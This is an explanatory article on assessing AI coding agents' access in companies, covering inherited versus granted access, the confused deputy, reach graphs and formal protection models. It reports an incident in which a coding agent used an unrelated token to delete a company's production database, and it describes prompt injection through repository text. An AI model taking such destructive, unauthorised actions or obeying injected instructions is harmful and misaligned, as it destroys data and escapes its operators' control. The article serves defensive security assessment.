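# Security assessment of AI agents in companies: inherited access and granted access

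## AI agents on company machines and the access they run with

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A coding agent, for example, opens a program's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a chatbot would only explain how to repair the program. Companies use agents for work such as software development, invoice processing and customer correspondence. Coding agents often run on the laptops that employees use for the rest of their work.

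An agent on a company laptop usually runs under the account of the employee who started it, so the operating system treats its actions as the employee's. The agent can therefore open the employee's files and use the passwords, keys and sign-ins on the machine, including ones that are unrelated to its task and that nobody decided to give it. A security assessor tries to establish how far this access extends and what harm it could cause.

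### Models, harnesses and tool connections

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine on which the work happens. Anthropic's glossary, for example, describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness and the model often run in different places. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the developer's laptop while the model runs in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a harness does not inherently isolate the model from the machine it works on. That isolation depends on the surrounding machine and its controls.

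A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model. Most coding agents come with a dozen or more, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *How coding agents work*, and the most powerful tools can run any terminal command or code. A tool connection gives the agent access to another system, such as a ticket tracker, a database or a mailbox.

Many tool connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a single replacement for the custom integrations that each new data source had required. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through this protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server can be a local process or a remote service.

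Local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers deserve an assessor's attention because an employee who installs one is running someone else's program under her own account. Under the protocol's specification (2025), the agent's software launches a standard local server as a subprocess on the laptop. The rules in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are optional and cover servers that communicate over the web. Standard local servers are supposed to skip those rules and take their credentials "from the environment", which in practice often means from named values that the launching program passes at startup. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers may have direct access to the user's system, and Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* adds that they usually work by executing operating-system commands.

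### One command, from text to operating system

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The harness combines its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the developer's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns text that includes, in an agreed format, the name of a tool and the input for it. For example, it might name the terminal tool and give the command `pytest tests/test_parser.py`, which runs one file of tests.

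So far nothing has happened on the laptop. The harness then extracts the tool call from the text, probably with a simple pattern match, as Willison describes, and executes it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in coding tools generally, with the model making tool calls and the software that hosts it carrying them out.

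To run the command, the harness asks the operating system to start a new process, which is a running instance of a program. Every process has an identity. Windows stores it, along with the process's privileges, in a security object called a process token, while macOS and Linux record a user account number for the process. A new process ordinarily inherits its identity from the process that started it. The developer started the harness, so the harness has the developer's identity, as do the test program it starts and any programs the tests start.

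When the test program opens a file, the operating system checks the file's permissions against the account the program runs under. That is the developer's account, so the system allows whatever the developer may do, whether a person or a model wrote the command. The harness then adds the output to the prompt, the model produces its next tool call, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for dozens of actions.

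The vendors say openly that their agents run with the user's access. Anthropic writes in *How Claude Code works*, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Wiesen writes that Codex by default has the permissions of a real user. Both products can put approval prompts or a sandbox (a confined space for running commands) between the model and the machine. But an approval prompt does not change which account the agent runs under. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code's manual mode, an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

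At least one agent runs commands under an account other than the developer's. Codex's current sandbox on Windows uses one of two local accounts that Codex creates for the purpose, while the harness stays under the developer's account. The separate accounts help to restrict writing and network traffic, but they can still read most of the developer's files. Wiesen explains that OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read what the real user can read, so the setup program gives the new accounts read access to the user's profile folder and other common locations. An assessor who saw only an unfamiliar user name in the list of running processes might wrongly conclude that those files were out of reach.

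### Where the agent runs

AI agents turn text into actions in much the same way everywhere, but the account they act under varies. Most of the agents an assessor will find in a company fall into three types of deployment.

A local agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account. Its environment includes whatever has accumulated there over months or years, such as project folders, saved keys and sign-ins that have not expired. The company controls the laptop, but the agent may send prompts, file contents and tool results to the model's provider.

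An agent can also run on a dedicated cloud machine or in a build pipeline, the automated sequence that compiles, tests and releases software whenever someone changes it. Nobody is at the keyboard, and the agent typically runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a program. What it can use depends on which secrets the pipeline or machine holds. In a pipeline, these may include the keys for releasing software to customers. Human review also tends to come later in these settings. Jha and colleagues sort coding agents into six levels by what a person must still approve. At the fourth level, L3, a developer supervises the session, and a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At the next level, the developer reviews only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same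 product can move between them.

Cloud machines differ a good deal in the credentials they hold. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI makes configured secrets available during machine setup and removes them before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the credential for the code-hosting service GitHub on its own servers and adds it to requests after they leave the agent's machine, which holds only a short-lived credential for that session. If a company hosts these sessions on its own infrastructure, the company becomes responsible for isolation, outgoing network traffic and code-hosting credentials. An assessor therefore needs to know who hosts a cloud machine and which secrets it holds.

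A vendor-hosted assistant signed in as the employee runs in a harness that the vendor operates, not on a company machine. The employee connects a mailbox, calendar or document store by signing in, and the vendor's platform may keep the resulting credential. The assistant cannot reach files on the employee's laptop unless the employee uploads them or connects the laptop, but its requests to the connected services carry the employee's authority. OpenAI makes the platform responsible for protecting the credentials it stores and enforcing the access it provides, and the company responsible for deciding who may use the assistant, which data and applications it may touch, and when someone must approve an action. An assessor cannot examine the vendor's machine as she would a laptop, so she has to work from the settings and logs of the connected services and whatever evidence the vendor will supply.

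A local agent can easily be mistaken for a hosted one. With Claude Code's Remote Control feature, an employee types into a web page and sees what looks like a hosted assistant, but the commands run on the employee's own laptop, with no cloud machine or sandbox involved. For a security assessment, this is a local agent. The useful facts are where the commands run and under which account, and the interface doesn't reliably show either.

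### The assessor's terms and the assessor's product

A principal is a person, program or service that a system recognises as the one making a request. A credential is a password, key, token or signed-in session that lets whoever holds it act as a principal. A service that accepts a developer's token will therefore ordinarily accept it from the developer's agent as well.

Least privilege means giving every principal only the access its work requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to this rule critical for agents. It gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. The agencies also advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted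 access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent with full access to a developer's account would seem to fail that standard even if it never misused the access. The guidance relies on constructed scenarios and does not measure how often such access leads to harm, so it is better read as a cautious policy than as an estimate of risk.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no account on the company's systems. An email to a mailbox that the agent monitors or a comment in a code repository may be enough, because the model receives the developer's request and the material it retrieves as one run of text, with no enforced separation between them.

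A threat model is a structured account of who or what might harm a system, how they could do it, and what protects against it. In a security assessment, assessors build a threat model for a particular system, check it against how the system actually runs, and report the result to the people who must decide what to do.

The assessment of an agent starts with an inventory. OpenAI recommends that it record each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. The assessor then has to state which outcomes would be damaging or irreversible, which untrusted material can influence the agent, and what independent limit would hold if the agent were mistaken or manipulated. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) adds when a person must approve an action and what records exist to explain the agent's behaviour afterwards.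 The assessment should also name the changes, such as a new tool or wider data access, that should trigger another review.

An example from OpenAI shows what such an assessment can find. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and propose a change for others to review, but not to put code into production. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The assessor traces how those instructions could lead to damage and identifies the control that would prevent it, such as a repository rule that blocks the unsafe change. The agent might still attempt the change, so the company needs to know whether the attempt could succeed. OpenAI sells agents and reports no test results with the example, but an assessor can ask the same question about any vendor's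 product.

### An example laptop

Take an invented developer with a bug to fix. The bug is in one code repository, a project's files together with their history. The developer opens that project on a company laptop, starts a local coding agent and asks it to find and repair the fault. The agent runs under the developer's account. Besides the project, the laptop holds the usual leftovers of a working life:

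| On the laptop | What it opens | Needed for the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting token | 40 repositories, including the one with the bug | 1 of the 40 |
| Cloud sign-in | 12 storage buckets (containers for files in a cloud service) | None |
| Database password, in another project's file | 1 database | No |
| Signed-in sessions | 1 mailbox and 1 wiki | Neither |

The figures are invented for illustration, and an actual laptop could hold far more or far less.

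These items are all ordinary, and so are the developer's reasons for having them. The token covers 40 repositories because the developer works, or once worked, on many projects. The database password is in a file because another program needed it there. The mailbox and the wiki stay signed in because logging in every hour is tiresome. When only the developer used the laptop, access to the other 39 repositories was there for later jobs. The agent starts with the same token, and the code-hosting service will accept it for any of the 40.

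## The difference between inherited and granted access

The code-hosting token on the example laptop works for 40 repositories, but the developer asked the agent to work on only one of them. An assessor can classify this access, and all other access on the laptop, by asking whether anyone decided that this agent should have it for this purpose. If someone did, the access is granted. If the agent has it only because of the user, process or machine it runs under, the access is inherited.

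A decision counts only if it covers the agent, the access and the purpose. Many real decisions cover less than that. The company decided that the developer should be able to work on all 40 repositories, but it was deciding about a person. Somebody saved the database password in a file, but for a different program. For the agent that is fixing the bug, the laptop sorts as follows:

| Access | The decision behind it | For this agent and task |
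|---|---|---|
| The repository with the bug | The developer asked the agent to fix it | Granted |
| The other 39 repositories | The company gave them to the developer for other work | Inherited |
| 12 storage buckets | The developer signed in for cloud work | Inherited |
| 1 database | Somebody saved the password for another program | Inherited |
| 1 mailbox and 1 wiki | The developer signed in to use them personally | Inherited |

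A scan of the laptop cannot produce the last column, because it depends on what people decided. The code-hosting service records that the token covers 40 repositories, but not whether anyone intended an agent to have that access. If a manager had approved a plan for the agent to rename a function in all 40, the agent's access to them would have been granted rather than inherited, even though it used the same token. So the assessor needs evidence of a decision, such as an approval record, a setting somebody chose for the agent, or the developer's request itself.

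The distinction applies to actions as well as places. If the token also allows the agent to delete repositories, a developer who asks it to fix a bug has not granted it permission to do so, even in the repository the developer named. Granted access can still be unsafe, because people can decide badly. An assessor can learn from the label only whether anybody has considered the access.

### Hardy's compiler and the billing file

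Long before AI agents existed, programs could do more than anyone intended. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. To let the compiler save statistics there on which language features people used, the staff gave it a licence to write files in SYSX, which also held the billing file. The compiler let users name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

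Tymshare's staff had decided that the compiler should write to the statistics file. It could also write to the billing file, which nobody had decided to allow, but only because its licence covered the whole directory.

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence. The compiler should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to apply. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, a program that another party induces to misuse its legitimate authority.

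The compiler had no good place for a repair. A check for the name SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a check for the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's words it "became wrong" when Tymshare added the licence. Reviewers would have found no fault in the compiler before that change. To find the fault when reviewing the change itself, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

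Tymshare first let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

A coding agent can have the same problem when its authority comes from the developer and some of its instructions come from a stranger's text in a repository. The problem is worse for the agent in one respect, because the compiler took only a file name from the user, whereas an agent may take a whole plan from something it reads.

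### Ambient authority

The compiler could use its licence just by naming a file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Their technical example is a Unix program opening a file. The program supplies a file name but no credential, and the account it runs under determines whether the request succeeds.

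Agents on laptops open files in this way too. Miller and colleagues also explain why operating systems rarely distinguish one program from another. Systems that attach a list of permitted users to each file need a fairly stable set of names, so in practice they group processes under user accounts. The file system therefore treats a developer's text editor and the developer's agent the same. The separate Windows accounts that OpenAI creates for Codex are a partial exception.

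Ambient authority, which is easy to confuse with inherited access, concerns how a program uses its access rather than how the program got it. When the agent opens the files of the project it is repairing, it uses ambient authority, but the developer granted that access. If the agent instead reads the database password in the other project's file and sends it to the database, the request does not rely on ambient authority, because the agent has selected a credential. The access is still inherited, because nobody decided that the agent should have it.

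Whether access is inherited or granted affects where an assessor looks. When an agent runs a command that uploads code, the upload program may fetch a saved token by itself, so the agent uses the token without ever reading it. Searching the agent's logs for the token would miss this use.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions determine what the program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority is the set of effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. To discover this, an analyst would have to know how Alice behaves as well as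 what the rules allow.

Alan Karp gave a more familiar example in a mailing-list discussion that began with David Nicol's *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read a home page's file, but the server shows its contents to every visitor who requests the page. Someone who checked only the permissions might wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

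In ordinary English, "permission" suggests that somebody agreed to something. Nicol proposed using the word in roughly that way, for what a policy allows, but Karp and Miller objected. Karp uses it to mean only the ability to call on a program or file. An assessor who reads in a system's settings that an agent "has permission" therefore cannot conclude that anyone granted the access. In the same discussion, Miller described the confused deputy as one of many faults in which a program has more authority than somebody intended. Inherited access is a common cause of this excess authority.

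Ordinary programs have had inherited access for decades. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the systems they describe, it runs with all of the user's authority, so it could search the user's email for information to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

They also use two Unix commands that copy a file to show why the excess can be hard to remove. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's authority over files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the open files to the program. The program needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still runs with the user's full authority.

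A coding agent is closer to `cp`. When a developer writes "fix the failing test", the agent has to find out which files matter, so nobody can list in advance the minimum access that such an open-ended request needs. This only partly justifies vendors letting agents inherit broad access, because a developer who may not know which files contain the bug still knows which project it is in and that the fix doesn't involve the mailbox.

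### Goel's taxonomy

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, applies some of these older ideas to agents that run in the cloud. Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes an agent as a combination of a model, a set of tools, an environment and the authority available to it. Risk arises when that authority exceeds the minimum for the task and spreads through the agent's use of tools. The taxonomy has six categories:

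| Category | What goes wrong | Example from Goel |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-intent mismatch | The agent has more powerful tools than its purpose requires | A coding agent uses a terminal to change files outside its review |
| Ambient authority leakage | The agent draws authority from its environment | An agent uses its container's cloud credentials to open storage buckets |
| Indirect secret exposure | Secrets escape through logs, errors or other side channels | A failed build writes keys into an error log |
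| State persistence and propagation | A change outlasts the task and affects later work | An agent creates a backdoor account |
| Prompt injection and instruction override | Text from outside replaces the agent's instructions | A comment in a repository tells the agent to delete all files |
| Composition and chaining | Harmless steps combine into a harmful one | Control of an input file leads to control over what the agent writes |

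Of the categories, only capability-intent mismatch and ambient authority leakage concern where excess access comes from. The others describe what can happen once an agent has it, or how someone exploits it. Goel says the categories overlap and often compound each other.

An agent with too many tools needs a different fix from one that draws authority from its environment. If the agent has a terminal it does not need, someone probably enabled it and can disable it. If the agent needs the terminal but the machine also holds a cloud sign-in, the tool list looks reasonable and the problem is in the environment. Goel, who also produced both problems in a small experiment, gives the example of a coding agent that needs a terminal to run tests. Every command it runs can read the credentials in its environment, so instructions hidden in a project's documentation could cause it to send those credentials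 to an attacker.

An assessor who reviewed only the agent's tools on the example laptop would see a file editor and a terminal, both sensible for fixing a bug, but not the 12 storage buckets. Goel uses "ambient authority" more broadly than Miller and colleagues do, to include any credential in the environment, even one that the agent must pick up and present.

### A credential in an unrelated file

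On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

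The agent needed a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also be used to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

Railway confirmed the central facts on its blog. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token covered the customer's whole account. Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. Crane is the only source for the claims that the token was in an unrelated file and that PocketOS had created it for domains.

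The two companies disagree about how avoidable the token's excess access was. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace or a project, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works. Abdelwahab does not mention a token that could only manage domains, so a project token might still have allowed a deletion within that project.

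By Crane's account, the access fails the test twice. Someone created a token for managing domains, but nobody decided that the agent should have it, and nobody at PocketOS decided that its holder should be able to delete a database. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had permission to read a file, which gave it the authority to destroy the company's data.

People easily mistake inherited access for granted access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code, but Crane describes no such decision. To fix the problem, a company that believes it granted the access will look for a setting to reverse, whereas PocketOS would have had to search its machines for forgotten tokens.

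### An employee who accepts everything

A critic could object that whoever started the agent allowed it to use everything the machine held. For example, a developer might read and understand the vendor's warning that the agent can do whatever the user can do, then start the agent anyway. Has the developer granted it access to the 12 storage buckets?

The developer decided to accept whatever access the account gives this agent, but may not remember the database password in the other project's file, let alone have a purpose for it. Hardy writes that a person who runs a program yields authority to it, but this doesn't mean that Tymshare's users each decided to let the compiler read their letters. Accepting inherited access in general does not make it granted access, though an assessor should record the acceptance because it shows who knew of the risk.

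Granted access can still be broad. If the developer asks the agent to search the mailbox for a customer's description of the bug, the agent has been granted access to read the mailbox for that task. Opening all 40 repositories to the agent would also count as a grant if someone had considered what they contained and why the agent needed them. However, the developer might not have the authority to grant access. The company gave the developer access for the developer's own work, and might not allow employees to pass it on to software. If the company's rules do not cover this, the assessor should ask the owner of the data.

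### A company agent with wider rights than the person asking

Some companies run one agent for many employees. Goel describes a scenario in which such an agent helps developers across an organisation and has credentials for proprietary code and internal services. A developer without access to a particular repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents. The agent uses its own credentials, so the developer receives code they don't have permission to read.

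The agent has granted access here, in the simple sense that somebody decided to give it access. But the grant may cover only some requests, even though the agent uses the same credential for all of them. If the company meant the agent to help people with code they were already entitled to see, nobody decided that it should read a restricted repository for this developer.

This is almost the same as Hardy's accident. The person asking lacks permission, the program has it, and the system checks only the program's permissions. Goel suggests tokens that carry the requesting user's permissions, so that the agent can do no more for a developer than the developer could do directly. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, has a separate entry for agents with elevated privileges or several users. MITRE recommends that companies give such an agent only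 the permissions its designated tasks require. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, since an agent that serves everyone may need everyone's combined access.

### A read-only tool that gains a write action

Suppose the developer's company approves an MCP server that lets the agent search the wiki. Six months later, the server's supplier releases an update that also lets the agent edit pages. The agent's connection to the server looks the same as before, and nobody at the company has approved the editing access.

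Searching is still granted access, but the new editing action is inherited, even though it came through an approved tool. The agent can edit pages because the server uses the developer's signed-in session, and the developer is allowed to edit them. If the session allowed only reading, editing would fail. This is an example of Karp's point in Nicol's discussion that a program's authority can change when the thing it calls changes its behaviour, even if its permission to make the call stays the same. An approval should therefore name the actions it covers, because a tool's name does not show which actions someone agreed to.

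People can also widen access themselves, gradually. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its job seems to involve only reading. When the job grows to include repairing what the agent finds, the team grants broader access than it intended instead of rethinking the role. The team decided to grant access, but its decision covered only part of what the agent received. An assessor would have to compare the role's stated purpose with the actions it now allows, and treat the excess as access nobody decided to grant.

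### The user's access as a ceiling

Security specialists disagree about whether the user's own access is a good enough limit for an agent. In the *ATLAS* entry for agents that represent a single user, AML.M0027, MITRE advises companies not to give an agent permissions that the user would not receive. The blog post *AI Agents Security* makes a bolder case for the same limit. Its author advises companies to treat an agent as an outsider with exactly the access of the user it represents, and says that many security concerns then disappear. The argument, including a third step that the author leaves unstated, runs:

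1. People can talk a model into misbehaving, so access rules must hold whatever the model does.
2. An agent with only the user's access cannot cause damage that the user could not cause.
3. The company has already accepted the damage that this user could cause.
4. The user's access is therefore a sufficient limit.

Both sides accept that access rules must not depend on the model's good behaviour. The claim about damage is also sound, provided that the services check the agent's requests against the user's rights. In the post's example of an online shop, a customer who persuades the shop's agent to look up a neighbour's orders gets nothing, because the agent can retrieve only the customer's own records. The same rule would have stopped the shared company agent's leak.

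It rules out less than it seems to, though, because an agent can cause damage that its user would not, as one reader objects in the comments under the post. Crane could presumably have deleted the PocketOS database with the same token, so the agent did nothing that its user could not have done.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the company has already accepted the risk. A company that gives a developer access to 40 repositories also expects the developer to know why a command is necessary and to leave the other 39 alone while fixing a bug in one. According to Abdelwahab, agents upset these expectations because they act faster than people, work from an interpretation of a task that can drift, and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no measurements, and Railway had an interest in attributing the deletion to the nature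 of agents. But the PocketOS agent did treat deleting a volume as a step towards fixing something else.

Someone other than the user may also gain control of the agent. MITRE's *Local AI Agent* warns that an attacker who takes over an agent's behaviour effectively gains the agent's level of access. The company accepted the risk of giving that access to the developer, but never considered giving it to someone who takes over the agent through a comment in a repository.

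In reply, the blog post distinguishes risks to the user from risks to the system. A swindler who persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards harms her but not her bank, whereas the same trick on a bank teller harms the bank. A reader who accepts this distinction still worries about users inside the system, such as a bank's representative or a developer with temporary access to production. This is probably the decisive point for agents on company machines. Employees have much more access than a shop's customers because the company trusts them, whereas the shop designed customer access for strangers.

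Microsoft advises companies to build an agent's roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as drafting a support ticket, rather than around teams or organisation charts. A person's access covers a whole job, and any one task needs only a little of it. Microsoft also warns that an agent's connections to email, files, tickets and code may each look low-risk, yet allow the agent to combine them in actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Limiting the agent to the user's access does not prevent this if the user has access to all four.

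Goel notes that tightly scoped tokens can complicate the work. If limits this narrow keep interrupting people, they will be tempted to act like the teams Microsoft describes, which hand out administrator roles to get a pilot project moving and never take them back. Roles designed around tasks also cannot replace the limit set by the user's own permissions. If a company gives an agent a role for answering questions about code, and nothing checks who is asking, the agent can show developers restricted repositories, just as the shared agent does.

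A company can apply both limits, so that the agent may do only what the user's rights and the task both allow. MITRE already calls for this in AML.M0027, which combines least privilege with a ceiling set by the user's rights. The dispute is over whether the ceiling is enough on its own. It may be nearly enough for a customer of an online shop, but on the example laptop it would still let the agent reach 40 repositories, although the bug is in only one of them.

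## How far a set of permissions extends

On the example laptop, the agent has direct access to 55 resources, counting each repository, storage bucket and other item separately. The task needs only one of them. The agent's reach is everything it can read, change or cause, directly or through further steps, so an assessor could list all 55 resources with their permissions and still understate it.

The list misses the further steps because each entry covers one account and one resource. A repository's entry may record that the developer can change its files, but not that a pipeline deploys every change to production, because that rule is in the pipeline's settings. A folder's entry does not show that a file inside it contains a credential, such as the token the agent found at PocketOS.

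### Calculating the reach

To find everything an agent can reach, an assessor starts with the resources it can use directly, adds whatever those resources unlock, and repeats this until nothing new appears. A resource can unlock another by containing a credential for it, by triggering a pipeline that has its own access, or by acting on request, as a shared company agent does when it fetches restricted code for anyone who asks.

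The resources and the links between them form a directed graph. Each resource is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever can use the first can thereby use the second. Let S be the set of resources the agent starts with. For any set of resources X, let N(X) be all the resources that an arrow from X leads to. The reach R is then the smallest set for which

R = S ∪ N(R)

Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point because following the arrows from R leads to nothing outside R. R must be the smallest such set so that it excludes anything the agent can't reach. For example, if two servers store each other's passwords and the agent can reach neither, adding both to R would still satisfy the equation, since each gives access to the other.

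A few lines of code are enough to find the reach:

```
reach    = starting resources
to_check = starting resources
while to_check is not empty:
    remove one resource from to_check
    for each resource it unlocks:
        if that resource is not in reach:
            add it to reach and to to_check
```

The program checks each resource once, so it always finishes, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. The order of the checks does not affect the result.

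Nodes often need to be more specific than "this repository". If a pipeline starts only when someone changes the code, the arrow to production should begin at permission to change the repository, and an agent with a read-only token would not reach production by this route. Some steps also need two things at once, such as a database key and a connection from inside the company's network. The program can handle these by adding the database to the reach only when both are already in it.

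The method assumes that the agent never loses access to one resource by gaining access to another. If changing a password ends the agent's other sessions, for example, the result may include combinations of access that the agent could not achieve in practice.

### From 1 resource to 59

Suppose that one of the other 39 repositories on the example laptop holds the code for three production services, the live programs that customers use. Whenever someone changes this code, a pipeline deploys the change to all three services without waiting for approval. The developer's token allows changes to the repository, so the agent can change what the services do. One service's configuration holds the key to a customer database. The agent could use this key without seeing it by adding code to that service.

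| Step | What the agent gains | How | Total resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The repository with the bug | The developer's request | 1 |
| Start | 39 repositories, 12 buckets, 1 database, 1 mailbox and 1 wiki | The developer's account | 55 |
| First round | 3 production services | A pipeline that one of the 39 repositories triggers | 58 |
| Second round | 1 customer database | A key in one service's configuration | 59 |
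| Third round | Nothing | No arrows lead anywhere new | 59 |

The total leaves out the tokens, the key and the pipeline, which are the arrows in this graph.

The last four resources increase the count by only 7%, but they include the live services and the customers' data. An assessor should therefore report the paths as well as the total. A path also shows where an enforced limit could stop the agent, if no other path leads to the same place.

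These figures assume that the mailbox gives access to nothing else. On a real laptop it might give access to much more, because many services send password-reset links by email, and each of those services would need an arrow from the mailbox. The calculated reach is too small if an arrow is missing and too large if an arrow doesn't work in practice, so the assessor needs evidence for the arrows as well as for the starting list. A pipeline's settings may be enough, but for a service that acts on request, the assessor has to find out how it responds to requests from other programs.

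### Why no method works for every system

The calculation uses a fixed graph, but an agent can change the graph as it works, for example by creating an account or sharing a file. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether any sequence of such changes could give a program a particular right.

The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. Commands change the table if certain rights are already present. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

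The proof relies on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols along an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that simulates any given machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, the model's term for a user or program, and the subject's rights record the symbol in the cell. Other rights record the machine's position and state. When the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, a command creates another subject. One right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can determine for every protection system whether the right will appear.

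The question remains undecidable even when commands can only add rights and never remove them, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. It becomes decidable if no command can create new users, programs or files, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it is then as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. They thought the time needed would probably grow exponentially. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, but considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the 1976 proof about the difficulty of that special case, which they describe in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

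An assessor can still analyse a particular laptop. Harrison and colleagues say that their result does not rule out answers about individual systems or restricted classes of systems. The reach calculation is feasible because it leaves out new nodes, so the assessor should also ask what the agent could create. If the developer's token can add a pipeline that uses the company's deployment key, the graph needs an arrow to production even though no such pipeline exists yet.

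The owner of a file can always share it, so almost every system would fail a literal safety test. In their 1976 paper, Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing "reliable" subjects from the table before running the test, meaning those who could pass on a right but whom the owner trusts not to. A company may reasonably treat a developer as reliable in this sense. When an agent runs under the developer's account, though, the assessor has to put that account back in the table, because the company's trust in the developer does not cover everything the agent might do.

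### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) showed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that a more restricted model could avoid the problem. They observed that simple protection rules can interact in such complex ways that informal arguments often miss something an attacker can use. Their approach became known as the take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder (1977) developed further in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

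*The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) sets out the model's four rules. The model's graph contains active subjects, such as users, and passive objects, such as files, and its arrows show who has which rights over what.

- **Take:** if A has the "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
- **Grant:** if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
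- **Create:** a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights over something.

Bishop proves that program A can get the right to read a database exactly when something in the graph already has that right and a suitable chain of subjects connects that holder to A. The chain must start at a subject that is A or can pass rights to A, and end at a subject that holds the right or can take it from the holder. Each subject in the chain must be connected to the next by a path of take rights that all point the same way, or by one where take rights lead in from both ends to a single grant right.

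A computer can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the original graph, even if subjects can create any number of new things. These additions don't make the check harder because, under the rules for passing on rights, a right to an existing database can only come from something that already has it.

The model also shows that a one-way connection can carry rights in both directions. Suppose A can take rights from B, but B has no rights over A. B creates an object and has take and grant rights over it. A takes the grant right from B and uses it to give the object A's right to a database. B then takes that right from the object. Both must cooperate, which two agents might do because the same attacker has manipulated them or because they are working on the same task. An assessor who draws a one-way arrow between two agents should therefore check whether access could also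 flow back.

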